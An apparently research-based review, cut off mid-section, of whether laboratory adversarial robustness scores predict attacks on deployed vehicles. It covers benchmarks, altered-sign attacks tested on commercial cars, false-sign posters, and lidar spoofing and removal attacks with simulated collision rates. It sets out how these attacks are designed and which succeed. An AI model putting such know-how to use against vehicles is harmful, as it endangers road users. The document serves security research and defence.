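# Do laboratory adversarial robustness results predict attacks on deployed autonomous systems?

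## What laboratory robustness tests measure and what counts as a field attack

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to cause a mistake. It matters for autonomous cars, drones and ships because they steer by software that uses sensor data to estimate what surrounds the vehicle and where the vehicle is. Learned models usually estimate the surroundings from camera images or from lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Most outdoor vehicles estimate their position using global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS, and many combine GNSS with other sensors, a technique called sensor fusion. An attacker who corrupts either estimate may send the vehicle the wrong way or stop it.

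An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model misread it. The usual example is a stop sign with stickers on it. Shepherd's *Three Paper Thursday* describes how Kevin Eykholt and co-workers computed a pattern resembling graffiti, printed it as stickers or as a poster, attached it to a stop sign and photographed the sign from a moving car. The poster worked best, making the model give the researchers' chosen wrong answer 100% of the time, both in the laboratory and from the moving car.

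Jamming overwhelms a radio signal with noise so that a receiver or control link loses it. For example, a small drone stops receiving its pilot's commands when a transmitter fills its control frequency with noise. Spoofing feeds a sensor or receiver a false signal that it processes as real. A ship's GPS receiver might pick up imitation satellite signals and compute a position several kilometres inland while the ship lies at anchor.

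Jamming a radio may well disable a system that contains a machine-learning model, but it is not an attack on the model, because it does not make the model misread anything. Spoofing sometimes attacks a model. Laser pulses that plant false points in a lidar scan mislead a learned object detector, whereas false satellite signals mislead a receiver that works by timing and geometry. The distinction matters because jamming and satellite spoofing have become routine in and around war zones, while laboratory work has concentrated on perception. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a review of 53 papers on the security of AI in self-driving cars, found that more than 86% of the work dealt with perception, mostly by camera.

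### How a benchmark computes robust accuracy

The standard laboratory measure is robust accuracy. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, which introduced a public ranking of defended image classifiers, define it as the fraction of test images that a model classifies correctly under every permitted alteration. Write x for an image, y for its correct label, f for the model and δ for the change to the image. For n test images and a limit ε:

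robust accuracy = (1/n) × the number of images i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The expression ‖δ‖∞ denotes the largest change to any single value in the image. The ranking with the most entries uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and ship, and limits this change to 8/255. Colour values normally run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift each of the 3,072 values in an image by at most eight steps, a change people seldom notice. The attacker may also change nothing, so an image the model misclassifies without an attack counts as a failure, and robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary ("clean") accuracy.

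Robustness to every δ is hard to measure because nobody can try all the permitted changes, and exact computation is intractable for networks of useful size. Benchmarks therefore run strong attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. Some of those images may have a permitted change that would fool the model but that the attacks missed, so the published score is an upper bound on the true one. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) also stress this in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

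RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks designed to run without manual tuning (Croce and Hein, 2020, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*). The core method is projected gradient descent. The attack computes how a small change in each pixel value would affect the model's error, shifts the values in the direction that raises the error, brings any value that exceeds the limit back within it, and repeats. Step size strongly affects the result, so AutoAttack starts with large steps. When progress stalls, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.

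AutoAttack's first two attacks follow the model's gradient, each using a different measure of error. The second measure is needed because the gradient of the usual one can round to zero on a very confident model, so the attack fails and a fragile model looks robust. The third attack searches for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, submits up to 5,000 trial images and needs no access to the model's internals. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

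A demonstration in the software package that Croce and colleagues distribute makes the arithmetic plain. A defended model classified 46 of 50 images correctly. The first attack broke 19 of those 46, and a second broke one of the remaining 27. That left 26 images, or 52%. (The model's official score, from the full procedure, is 59.53%; fifty images make a small sample.)

A model's robustness score depends considerably on the strength of the attack used to test it. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, they obtained lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in nearly every case, and by more than ten percentage points for 13 models. A smaller gap still appears in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), where one classifier trained on the larger ImageNet collection scores 48.4% under ordinary projected gradient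 descent and 42.4% under AutoAttack on the same images.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 defended models in the main CIFAR-10 ranking, all published between 2018 and 2024, with a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. The highest AutoAttack score was 75.28%. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) achieved it by suppressing small fluctuations inside a network that others had already hardened. The model table in the RobustBench package lists the same model at 73.10% and ranks another first, at 73.71%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks that other model first. The MeanSparse model's two scores probably differ because the package table records the lowest accuracy any known attack has achieved, and an attack outside AutoAttack lowered the model's accuracy further. An ordinary undefended network in the same table has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust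 accuracy.

A newer defence, *DIGN* (2026), reports 76.11% accuracy under AutoAttack. It relies on noise, and RobustBench excludes randomised classifiers because randomness can make standard attacks fail without making a model much more robust. The figure is not comparable with the others until the defence has been tested against an attack designed for it.

A robust accuracy of 100% is not the right target either. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the 73.71% model, predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% regardless of training compute. In a small test, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly a tenth of those images no longer matched their original labels.

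### Threat models, and the two levels of success

Every such score depends on a threat model, a set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In RobustBench, the attacker wants any wrong answer, knows the model completely and can change every pixel slightly. An attacker beside a road seldom knows the model and cannot change the pixels in the camera's memory, but can make far more conspicuous changes than the benchmark allows, such as putting up a poster or applying a coat of paint. Croce and colleagues themselves call robustness to small alterations "necessary but not sufficient".

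Networks defended against changes within the limit can do worse than undefended ones on changes outside it. In a test with heavy artificial fog on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, which the RobustBench package includes as an example, an undefended network classified 74.4% correctly and three defended ones between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable case for defended networks, and the same kind of training helps on average across all types of image corruption. But a vehicle's maker could not infer performance in fog from the leaderboard.

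A white-box attack uses knowledge of the target model's internals, and a black-box attack is made without it. In a transfer attack, a common black-box method, the attacker computes an alteration on their own model and then tries it on the target, where it may fail. Shepherd recounts that Jiajun Lu and co-workers, with the cooperation of Eykholt's group, showed images of the altered stop signs to two widely used object detectors, and that the targeted attack never succeeded. Of the driving attacks that Shen and colleagues reviewed, 66.7% assumed full knowledge of the target, 9.3% assumed none, and the rest assumed partial knowledge.

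The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated aim. It means little unless the reader knows whether researchers measured it at the model level, where success means that the perception model gives a wrong output, or at the system level, where the whole vehicle must behave wrongly. Shen and colleagues found that only 25.4% of the studies they reviewed had tested the system level. To see what difference this makes, they simulated a car driving towards stop signs altered by three published methods for hiding the signs from a detector, at five speeds, in three kinds of light and three kinds of weather.

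The detector failed about as badly as the original papers had reported. One method hid the sign in more than 90% of video frames within ten metres, and the other two, at 10 miles per hour, hid it for 50 consecutive frames. But the first method made the car run the stop line only at 10 miles per hour, not at 15 to 30, and the other two never did. The car otherwise stopped because it had detected the sign from further away and its tracking software kept the sign in memory after the detector lost it. The test simulated a single design, with tracking settings that the researchers chose from published recommendations, so the exact failure rates may not apply to other vehicles. However, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that commercial systems commonly have a similar memory.

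### From attack to harm

One can write the path from an attacker's intention to an injury or a loss as a product:

expected harms per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt fools the model × chance that the system then misbehaves × chance that the misbehaviour causes harm

Each probability is conditional on the previous step. A hidden stop sign at an empty crossing may lead to a traffic violation but no harm, while a small position error in a narrow channel may put a ship aground.

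A robustness benchmark estimates only the chance that an attempted attack fools the model, and only under the benchmark's own threat model. For the leading CIFAR-10 entry, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, the attacks succeeded on about 21% of the images that the model would otherwise have classified correctly. Someone attacking a deployed system with paint may have a lower chance of success, because they lack the white-box knowledge that made the 21% possible, or a higher one, because they are free of the benchmark's limit on visible change. Without further evidence, nobody can say which effect is larger, so the benchmark figure is neither an upper nor a lower bound on that attacker's chance of success.

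The same caution applies outside vision. *COPEX* (2026), which tests attacks on language models connected to outside tools, notes that its attack success rates measure how susceptible a system is once an attack has reached it. It adds that real-world exploitability also depends on how common the attacks are, what access they need and what they cost.

For jamming, the second factor is the chance that a receiver or control link fails, which depends on transmitter power, distance and antenna design. Robust accuracy does not affect that chance. A drone whose image classifier has perfect robust accuracy could still crash if it loses its control link.

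### Four things a laboratory result might predict

"Predict" can mean several things, and a laboratory result may do well on one and badly on another.

A laboratory robustness result may predict that a deployed system has a weakness. The laboratory evidence for this is strong, at least for image models. Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometrical explanation. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the set of images that the model confidently assigns to one class spreads through about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while natural photographs of that class occupy roughly 20. Almost any picture is therefore close to images that the model gets wrong. Even in the most robust of the 18 networks they compared, the set had far more dimensions than the natural photographs. On this explanation, we should expect a deployed vision model to have adversarial examples unless someone shows otherwise,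 but it doesn't follow that a particular printed pattern will cause an error when seen through a moving camera.

Second, laboratory results might predict which technique attackers will use. Researchers tend to favour new techniques that work on models they can inspect. An attacker may care more about price, speed and the risk of getting caught, and may prefer to cover a camera with a cloth. The prediction is correct only if attackers in the field use the technique studied in the laboratory or a close variant of it; harm to a vehicle with cameras is not enough.

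An operator can't use a robustness score, however carefully measured, to estimate whether to expect one attack a year or a thousand. A success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed, and in an experiment the researchers make all the attempts themselves.

The last thing to predict is an attack's effect on the vehicle and the people around it. System-level tests can inform this prediction if the tested vehicle resembles the deployed one. Model-level tests, which make up most of the literature, leave out the tracking, sensor fusion and human intervention that may compensate for an error, as well as anything that may make it worse.

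### What counts as field evidence

The field record consists of documented attacks on systems in actual use. It excludes experiments, even those conducted outdoors. Researchers who put a doctored sign beside a public road and drive their own car past it have run a realistic test, which may be strong evidence about effects but does not show who attacks or how often. The record also excludes failures that nobody intended to cause. For example, a car may brake for a picture of a pedestrian on the back of a bus because the input is out of distribution, meaning unlike the data its model was trained on. Such a failure may reveal a weakness that an attacker could exploit.

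Reports that qualify vary in what they establish. A photograph of a vehicle painted in a strange pattern is evidence of an attempt, and perhaps of a method, but not that a model misread the vehicle. Showing that would require the other side's video, its logs or a recovered device on which to repeat the encounter. When receivers over a wide area record the same false position at the same moment, the effect of satellite interference is easy to establish, but the transmitter's operator and intended target remain uncertain. Claims by a party to a war about its own successes need independent support.

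A lack of recorded attacks using adversarial examples is hard to interpret. A successful one may look to the victim like an ordinary malfunction, and companies and armed forces both have reasons to keep their logs private. Jamming is obvious to everyone in range, so a count of known incidents will overstate its share by an unknown amount. Academic work has done little to correct this. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) examined nine sources on how to evaluate robustness and found no prospective field study of adversarial incidents in production among them. The selection is small, but it includes AutoAttack and RobustBench, which most published scores rely on.

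## Altered traffic signs, tested on cars sold to the public

Traffic signs are a common target for physical adversarial examples because they are easy to reach and matter for safety. Researchers have also tested altered signs on several car models sold to the public, so for this attack we can compare laboratory figures with how those cars behave.

### How altered signs came to fool detectors

*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) credits Kurakin and co-workers with the first physical demonstration, in 2016. They printed altered images, photographed the prints with a phone at close range, and found that a classifier still misread them.

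That result did not show whether altered images could mislead a car, whose camera views a sign from changing distances and angles. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that existing adversarial examples could not. They altered photographs of stop signs so that YOLO, a widely used object detector, missed the signs, then printed the results on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. With one attack, YOLO found the altered prints 45% as often as unaltered ones at 0.5 metres and 96% as often at 1.5 metres. The researchers concluded that a car would misread such a sign only over a short stretch of road, and that adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact". The evidence did not fully support these conclusions, because YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered prints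 at 1.5 metres and none of the attacks was designed to work across changing distances.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, made the altered stop signs described earlier using RP2 (Robust Physical Perturbations), a method that searches for a single pattern that works under many viewing conditions. The stickers were less reliable than the poster but still worked in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

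A classifier only labels an image of a sign, but a car needs a detector, which must also find the sign in the whole scene. Lu's group tested detectors for this reason in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), mentioned earlier. Two months later, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) built signs that did fool detectors, but the alterations had to be large.

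Researchers soon developed two kinds of attack on detectors: hiding attacks, which keep a detector from reporting a real sign, and appearing attacks, which make it report a sign that is not there. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) extended RP2 to both. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) introduced another method for both, SIB, and tested it on video of a real stop sign. Wei Jia and co-workers followed in 2022 with FTE, presented in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*. The patterns were seldom subtle. *ShapeShifter* (2018), which presents another attack on detectors, acknowledges that a person would probably notice the alterations.

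### Early tests on Teslas

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes 18 months of work by the security company's researchers, who tested two 2016 Teslas equipped with a Mobileye camera. Four stickers designed to fool the researchers' own classifier made the camera read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The researchers then removed stickers until only a strip of black tape about two inches long remained, extending the middle bar of the 3, and the camera still read the sign as 85 mph.

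The tape made a Tesla accelerate on its own, because its cruise control could adopt the speed on the sign. The researchers braked well before the car reached 85 mph. The attack succeeded at the system level, although the driver had to double-tap a lever to engage cruise control. The computed stickers also seem unnecessary, since anyone can turn a 3 into something like an 8 without a model. A 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera did not misread the sign, but McAfee describes that test as very limited.

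The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) lists other tests on Teslas, including one in which false road markings led Autopilot into the oncoming lane. Tests on a single make can prove that a weakness exists, but they give little idea of how common it is.

### Three published attacks on four recent cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in February 2025, describes the first attempt to run several published attacks on several commercial cars. The researchers rented or borrowed four cars of model year 2023 or 2024. They listed the models as the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but one of these five is a decoy, included to protect the makers.

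The researchers tested hiding attacks on STOP signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs, using RP2, SIB and FTE. None of the three original teams had released its code, so the researchers rebuilt the attacks. Their versions of RP2 and FTE came within three percentage points of the success rates in the original papers, and their version of SIB succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the original. Because the software in the cars is secret, the researchers computed each attack on two publicly available detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and used the resulting patterns as transfer attacks on the cars.

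One car recognised only STOP signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both. The researchers tested six patterns against each of these five functions, trying each of the 30 combinations three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver would need it, that is, before the car passed a STOP sign or as it passed a speed-limit sign. Without an attack, every car displayed every sign it supported.

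Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three. The system-level success rate was therefore 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to unfamiliar models. Both successful attacks hid the STOP sign from the same car, which still recognised the speed-limit sign under every attack.

One of the two successful patterns was an RP2 pattern computed on Faster R-CNN. The original RP2 paper had reported only 18.9% transfer, so the laboratory figure was far too low. FTE had the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, but failed on every car, although its paper had reported fooling one unnamed commercial model. Laboratory figures can therefore be too low or too high, and here the published figures also ranked the attacks incorrectly.

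The 6.67% is an average over combinations that the researchers chose in advance. An attacker targeting one model of car could rent one, try many patterns on it and use only those that worked. Against the vulnerable car, the success rate in the same conditions might then be close to 100%. An attacker targeting passing cars of all makes would do much worse.

The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems generous, because they count all sales of all five brands, including the decoy, and assume that one tested model represents everything its maker sells. UC Irvine (2025), where most of the team worked, announced that cheap attacks can hide signs from some autonomous vehicles and make nonexistent signs appear to others. On cars, the researchers tested only attacks that hide signs, and most of those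 attacks failed.

### Why a car's memory favours false signs over hidden ones

The researchers attribute the poor results of hiding attacks to a design they call spatial memorization. They showed a stationary car a sign for one or three seconds, removed the sign, waited between 20 and 60 seconds and then drove past where it had stood. Three of the four cars behaved in every run as if the sign were still there. They kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position, however long that took, whereas ordinary object tracking keeps a lost object for about three seconds at most.

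A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a car has n separate moments at which it could detect a sign, and that an attack succeeds at each moment with probability p, independently of the others. To hide a real sign, the attack must succeed every time. To create a false sign, it need succeed only once:

chance of hiding a sign = pⁿ

chance of creating a sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.9 and n = 10, the chance of hiding the sign is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and the chance of creating one is 1 − 0.1¹⁰, or almost exactly 100%. Even an appearing attack with p = 0.1 would create a sign about 65% of the time. A 90% success rate against the model can therefore lead to very different success rates against the whole system, depending on whether the attacker wants to hide a sign or create one.

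In practice the moments are not independent, because successive video frames look similar. If an attack either worked at every moment or failed at every moment, both chances would equal p. The true chances probably lie between p and the values the formulas give, so the formulas exaggerate the difference between hiding and creating a sign.

The study's own metrics, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks, refine this arithmetic by letting success vary with distance. Let d be the distance from which the detector normally finds the sign, v the car's speed and t the time it needs to memorise a sign. The car then has d/(vt) moments at which it could memorise the sign. If researchers measure the per-frame success rate fᵢ in each of k equal bands of distance, then:

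SysHA = the product over all k bands of fᵢ^(d/(kvt))

SysAA = 1 − the product over all k bands of (1 − fᵢ)^(d/(kvt))

At 30 mph, a car covers 30 metres in a little over two seconds. That gives it about two chances to memorise a sign if memorising takes one second, and about 45 if a single frame is enough. The experiments showed only that one second is enough, so the researchers averaged the metrics over memorising times from 0.05 to 1 second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. The results are estimates for academic detectors with an assumed memory and were not measured on cars.

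The table gives the white-box estimates for STOP signs beside the results of the transfer attacks on cars.

| Hiding attack | Transfer success in original paper | Combinations that worked on cars | Average per-frame success, white-box | SysHA, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

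The success rates of RP2 and FTE fall to 6.6% or less even when the attacker knows the detector completely, because a hiding attack can fail if it works poorly at just a few distances. RP2 hid the sign in every frame between 25 and 30 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where a car with a memory would have another chance to detect it. When the researchers transferred the three attacks to six other academic detectors, average success was 39.1% measured per frame but 12.6% measured by SysHA.

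Appearing attacks benefit from the same memory. SIB's appearing attack scored 87.6% by SysAA in the white-box setting and 64.2% when transferred. The memory also reduces the benefit of some laboratory improvements. Nesting one pattern inside another, so that each works at a different distance, raised the per-frame success of an RP2 appearing attack by 22 percentage points but barely changed its SysAA score, because the simpler version already scored 98.2%.

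Sign memorisation cannot fully explain why attacks failed on real cars. The one car that did not memorise signs resisted all six patterns, and the only car fooled by any pattern did memorise them. Differences between the cars' detectors, which outsiders cannot inspect, probably mattered at least as much.

### From a missed sign to a missed stop

A car that fails to display a sign does not necessarily drive through the junction. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, examined whether hiding attacks would make a self-driving car cross the stop line.

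They printed full-size STOP signs with RP2, SIB or FTE patterns, placed them at the roadside and filmed them from 45 metres away down to 4. They measured how often a detector missed the sign in each short stretch of road, then simulated a car that missed the sign at those rates. The simulated car had a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system and standard steering and speed controllers.

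The attacks had model-level success rates between 5.2% and 71.2% across five attack-detector pairs. None of them made the car cross the stop line in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLO v3 detected the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames, more than enough for the tracker to keep tracking it until braking began.

Wang and colleagues traced the failure to two choices in how the attacks were designed. Earlier researchers had optimised their patterns for signs of all sizes in the image equally, but a camera in a moving car does not record all sizes equally often. A sign of real width L at distance D has width s = Lf/D in the image, where f is the camera's focal length. If the car starts at distance D₀ and drives at constant speed v while the camera takes η frames per second, the number of frames before the sign reaches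 width s is:

F = (D₀ − Lf/s) × η/v

Differentiating with respect to s gives ηLf/(vs²), so the camera records a sign at 30 pixels wide about four times as often as at 60. An attack that weights both sizes equally gives too much weight to close-up views.

The other mistake was to include distances that hardly affect the outcome. Hiding the sign makes no difference when the car is too close to stop or too far away for the detector to find even an unaltered sign. The researchers' redesigned method, SysAdv, concentrates on the distances between these limits and weights sign sizes by 1/s².

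SysAdv raised model-level success by 17 to 21 percentage points. At the system level, the share of runs in which the car crossed the line rose from zero to an average of about 70% across six combinations of attack and speed. The share ranged from 10% for FTE against YOLO v5 at 25 mph, even after a further adjustment, to 100% for the same pair at 35 mph. The moderate improvement in the laboratory score had a large effect because the additional misses came just before the car had to brake.

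The finding that the older attacks were harmless also depends on the task and the car. An older T-shirt pattern for hiding a pedestrian caused collisions in about 47% of simulated runs, and the redesigned pattern caused them in 82%. When the simulated car braked more gently, the original FTE attack made it miss the stop line in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracking settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system.

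The simulation also dropped detections at random. Real misses tend to occur in runs, and a tracker loses a sign after a run of misses, so the simulation may have understated the attacks' effect.

### False signs on commercial cars

If memory makes signs easier to fake than to hide, appearing attacks should work better on real cars than hiding attacks. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested this with DiffSign. It uses a text-to-image model, which turns random noise into a picture that matches a written description. DiffSign repeatedly adjusts the noise until YOLO v5 detects the chosen sign in the picture, while keeping the picture close to a description that leaves out features people use to recognize the sign. For example, a painted ghost may replace the word "STOP".

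DiffSign exploits a difference in how people and detectors recognise signs. When the researchers removed the text from a STOP sign's description, only 19% of people recognised the resulting images as STOP signs, but the detector still did so 82% of the time. The images were still noticeable, however. In a survey of 121 people, only 41% thought a DiffSign image was likely to appear in daily life.

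The researchers printed the patterns as posters 60 centimetres square and drove two commercial cars past them, ten times in each setup. The posters imitated a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign and stood directly ahead of the car or to one side. The car displayed the false sign in 97% of runs. The researchers moved the car away and cleared its memory between runs so that a detection in one run could not carry over into the next.

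The contrast with 6.67% for hiding attacks is consistent with the arithmetic, but memory may not be the only cause. The two studies used different attacks and signs, and DiffSign also transferred unusually well to academic detectors. On video of false STOP signs, its model-level success ranged from 64% on YOLO v4 to 100% on Faster R-CNN. Against YOLO v5, the false STOP sign worked in 85.4% of frames on sunny days but 47.8% at night, while the false speed-limit sign stayed above 96% in both conditions.

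A single detection may be enough to put a false sign on a dashboard, but a car will stop for the sign only if the detection comes early enough. In simulation, DiffSign caused an unnecessary stop in all ten runs, while SIB and two versions of another appearing attack never did. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to detection range. In outdoor video, the detector picked up SIB's false sign only within about 15 metres, but DiffSign's at up to 30 metres.

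*Dynamic Deception* (2026) reports a similar gap for patterns on the T-shirts of pedestrians who walk close together. Some patterns often made the detector report a STOP sign but did not make the vehicle stop, and the paper leaves the reason to future research.

### Success by distance, and what defences achieve

The distance at which a pattern works may depend on the camera and detector. In the 2023 study, a SysAdv pattern hid a STOP sign from YOLO v5 in 93.4% of frames between 20 and 25 metres and in none between 5 and 10. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a SysAdv patch on a private road with a small version of YOLO and found nearly the reverse. The patch had no effect between 20 and 12 metres, hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in all frames between 8 and 4, and then dropped to 46%. The researchers think the camera could not capture enough of the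 pattern from further away. A patch that starts working at 12 metres is probably too late if the car needs 15 metres to stop.

Their defence, AdROD, generates up to ten slightly different versions of the detector for every video frame. Each version also shuffles the pixels within small blocks of the image differently. A patch that fools one version seldom fools the others, and AdROD combines their outputs. On the private road, it reduced the patch's average success to 2.5% of frames. AdROD was less effective at a vehicle security challenge run by a third party, which used a wide-angle camera on a car travelling at 20 km/h. There it reduced success from 75.9% to 31.0% for one patch and from 71.9% to 21.9% for another.

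In simulation, the version that always runs ten detectors missed no stops at speeds up to 40 km/h, but it cut the processing rate on a small onboard computer from 66.9 frames per second to 5.4. Another version activates the extra detectors only when a tracked object suddenly vanishes. It averaged 13.9 frames per second under attack and occasionally missed a stop at 40 km/h.

Wu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the defence worked but not the random numbers it used. These attackers raised the model-level attack success rate from 19.5% to at most 25.7%. Ordinary adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, was similarly effective against patches on STOP signs. But a detector trained this way still failed on more than half of the images with the patch on a car.

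AdROD does not address false signs, the kind of attack that worked best on commercial cars. Ma and colleagues tested three defences designed to detect suspicious patches. DiffSign still succeeded 44% of the time against the most effective one, which also reduced detection of genuine signs to 4%. Another preserved 97% of genuine detections, but DiffSign succeeded against it 83% of the time.

Other recent work tests signs in conditions very different from those on a road. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a defence that raised correct readings of a patched 35 mph sign from 6 of 16 to 12 of 16, across four photographs and four networks. The most distant photograph was taken from 4.58 metres. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which places patterns along the edges of signs, still used A4 prints, as Lu's group did in 2017.

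*RACF* (2026) ran ten trials per setting to test whether a vehicle would obey a STOP sign with a patch placed over its image. Success depended mainly on how much of the sign the patch covered.

### Limits of the tests, and reports of malicious use

The tests on commercial cars were small, with three runs per combination, so any single result is very uncertain. They took place in favourable weather, and neither study tested the cars in rain or at night. The cars may also have received new software since.

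The hiding tests may have understated how often an attack would keep a sign off the display at normal speeds, because the cars were driven slowly. At 5 mph, a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres before a sign. If it has one independent chance per second to memorise the sign, and the attack defeats each chance with probability p = 0.9, the sign stays hidden about 24% of the time. At 30 mph, the car has only about two chances, and the sign stays hidden about 79% of the time. The effect of speed on stopping is more complicated, since a faster car must detect the sign from further away. In the simulation by Shen's team described earlier, the one attack that made the car run the stop line did so only at the lowest speed.

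All these cars had driver-assistance systems, and none was driverless. In the two studies of commercial cars, the researchers recorded what appeared on the display, not whether the car braked or accelerated. A driver can ignore a wrong speed limit on the dashboard. In McAfee's test, however, the Tesla acted on the sign it misread.

A web search for malicious use of altered signs against vehicles on public roads found only research demonstrations. The search did not cover news archives, so it is weak evidence that no such attack has happened. In 2020, McAfee thought an adversary could feasibly cause harm this way but called the work "highly academic at this time". *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that covering a sign or knocking it over takes less effort. Many people who saw McAfee's taped speed-limit sign did not realise anyone had altered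 it, so an attack could also go unnoticed.

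## Driverless taxis: laser attacks in research, obstruction in the street

In the tests on altered signs, a person in the driving seat could overrule the car. A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, has nobody at the wheel, so a perception error can lead directly to braking or steering. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis in several US cities. In 2023, both Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors company, operated robotaxis in San Francisco. Almost all robotaxi services use lidar, which security researchers have studied closely.

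### How a laser can mislead lidar

A lidar sends out a short pulse of laser light and times the echo. If c is the speed of light and the echo returns after time t, then:

distance = c × t / 2

The division by two accounts for the light travelling to the object and back. An echo after 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) means the object is 30 metres away, and a timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres. The lidar repeats the measurement in many directions to build a point cloud, a three-dimensional set of points that software uses to detect vehicles and people.

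A simple lidar receiver registers any strong enough pulse of the right wavelength, whoever sent it. In an injection attack, the attacker sends pulses timed to look like echoes from an object that is not there. This requires knowing when the lidar will fire in each direction, so it is a white-box attack on the sensor. In a removal attack, the attacker floods the receiver with pulses, so it records random times and scatters the points belonging to a real object. Flooding requires no knowledge of the firing pattern and resembles radio jamming.

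Early attacks that injected false lidar points produced too few to look like a car. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports that replaying spoofed points never created an obstacle in Baidu's Apollo driving system. A real vehicle about seven metres away produced many more points, over a wider angle, than the attack did. Researchers therefore looked for weaknesses in the machine-learning detectors and found that 60 to 200 well-placed points could pass for a vehicle.

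### Which assumptions failed on newer lidars

Most of this work used a single old lidar, the Velodyne VLP-16. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) studied nine lidars from two generations. With better equipment, they injected more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16's data. A nearby car produces about 2,000, so an attacker could fake a complete car and no longer needed to exploit a weakness in the detector. A more robust detector would not help much, because even a perfect one should report a car when the sensor data contain all of its points.

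However, the researchers could draw a chosen shape only on the VLP-16, and the earlier injection attacks had all assumed that the attacker could do this. Another first-generation model fires two pulses at once, and the attacker cannot respond to them separately. Newer lidars vary the time between pulses at random or send pulses in a recognisable pattern, known as fingerprinting. These features, which manufacturers added to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other, also keep an attacker from timing false echoes precisely.

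Random timing made injection attacks less successful, but how much less depended on the detector's training data. Sato and colleagues modelled the timing of five newer lidars and tested five detector designs. Average model-level success was between 16% and 34%, compared with 80% to 100% without random timing. But when they trained one design on five datasets, average success ranged from 10% to 100%. The two versions that were easiest to fool could recognise a car from as few as ten points.

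The same sensitivity made those two versions harder to fool with removal attacks. Versions that resisted false objects well were generally more vulnerable to removal attacks, so a detector's score against one kind of attack may be a poor guide to its performance against the other.

Removal attacks still worked on most of the newer lidars. In an outdoor test, five real cars disappeared from Apollo's detector for more than ten seconds. The researchers then simulated a car running Apollo as it approached a parked car at 40 km/h. They ran ten trials for each lidar and each distance at which the attack began.

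| Lidar | Collisions, attack from 10 m | From 15 m | From 18 to 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16, first generation | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| VLP-32c, first generation | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Helios, random timing | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
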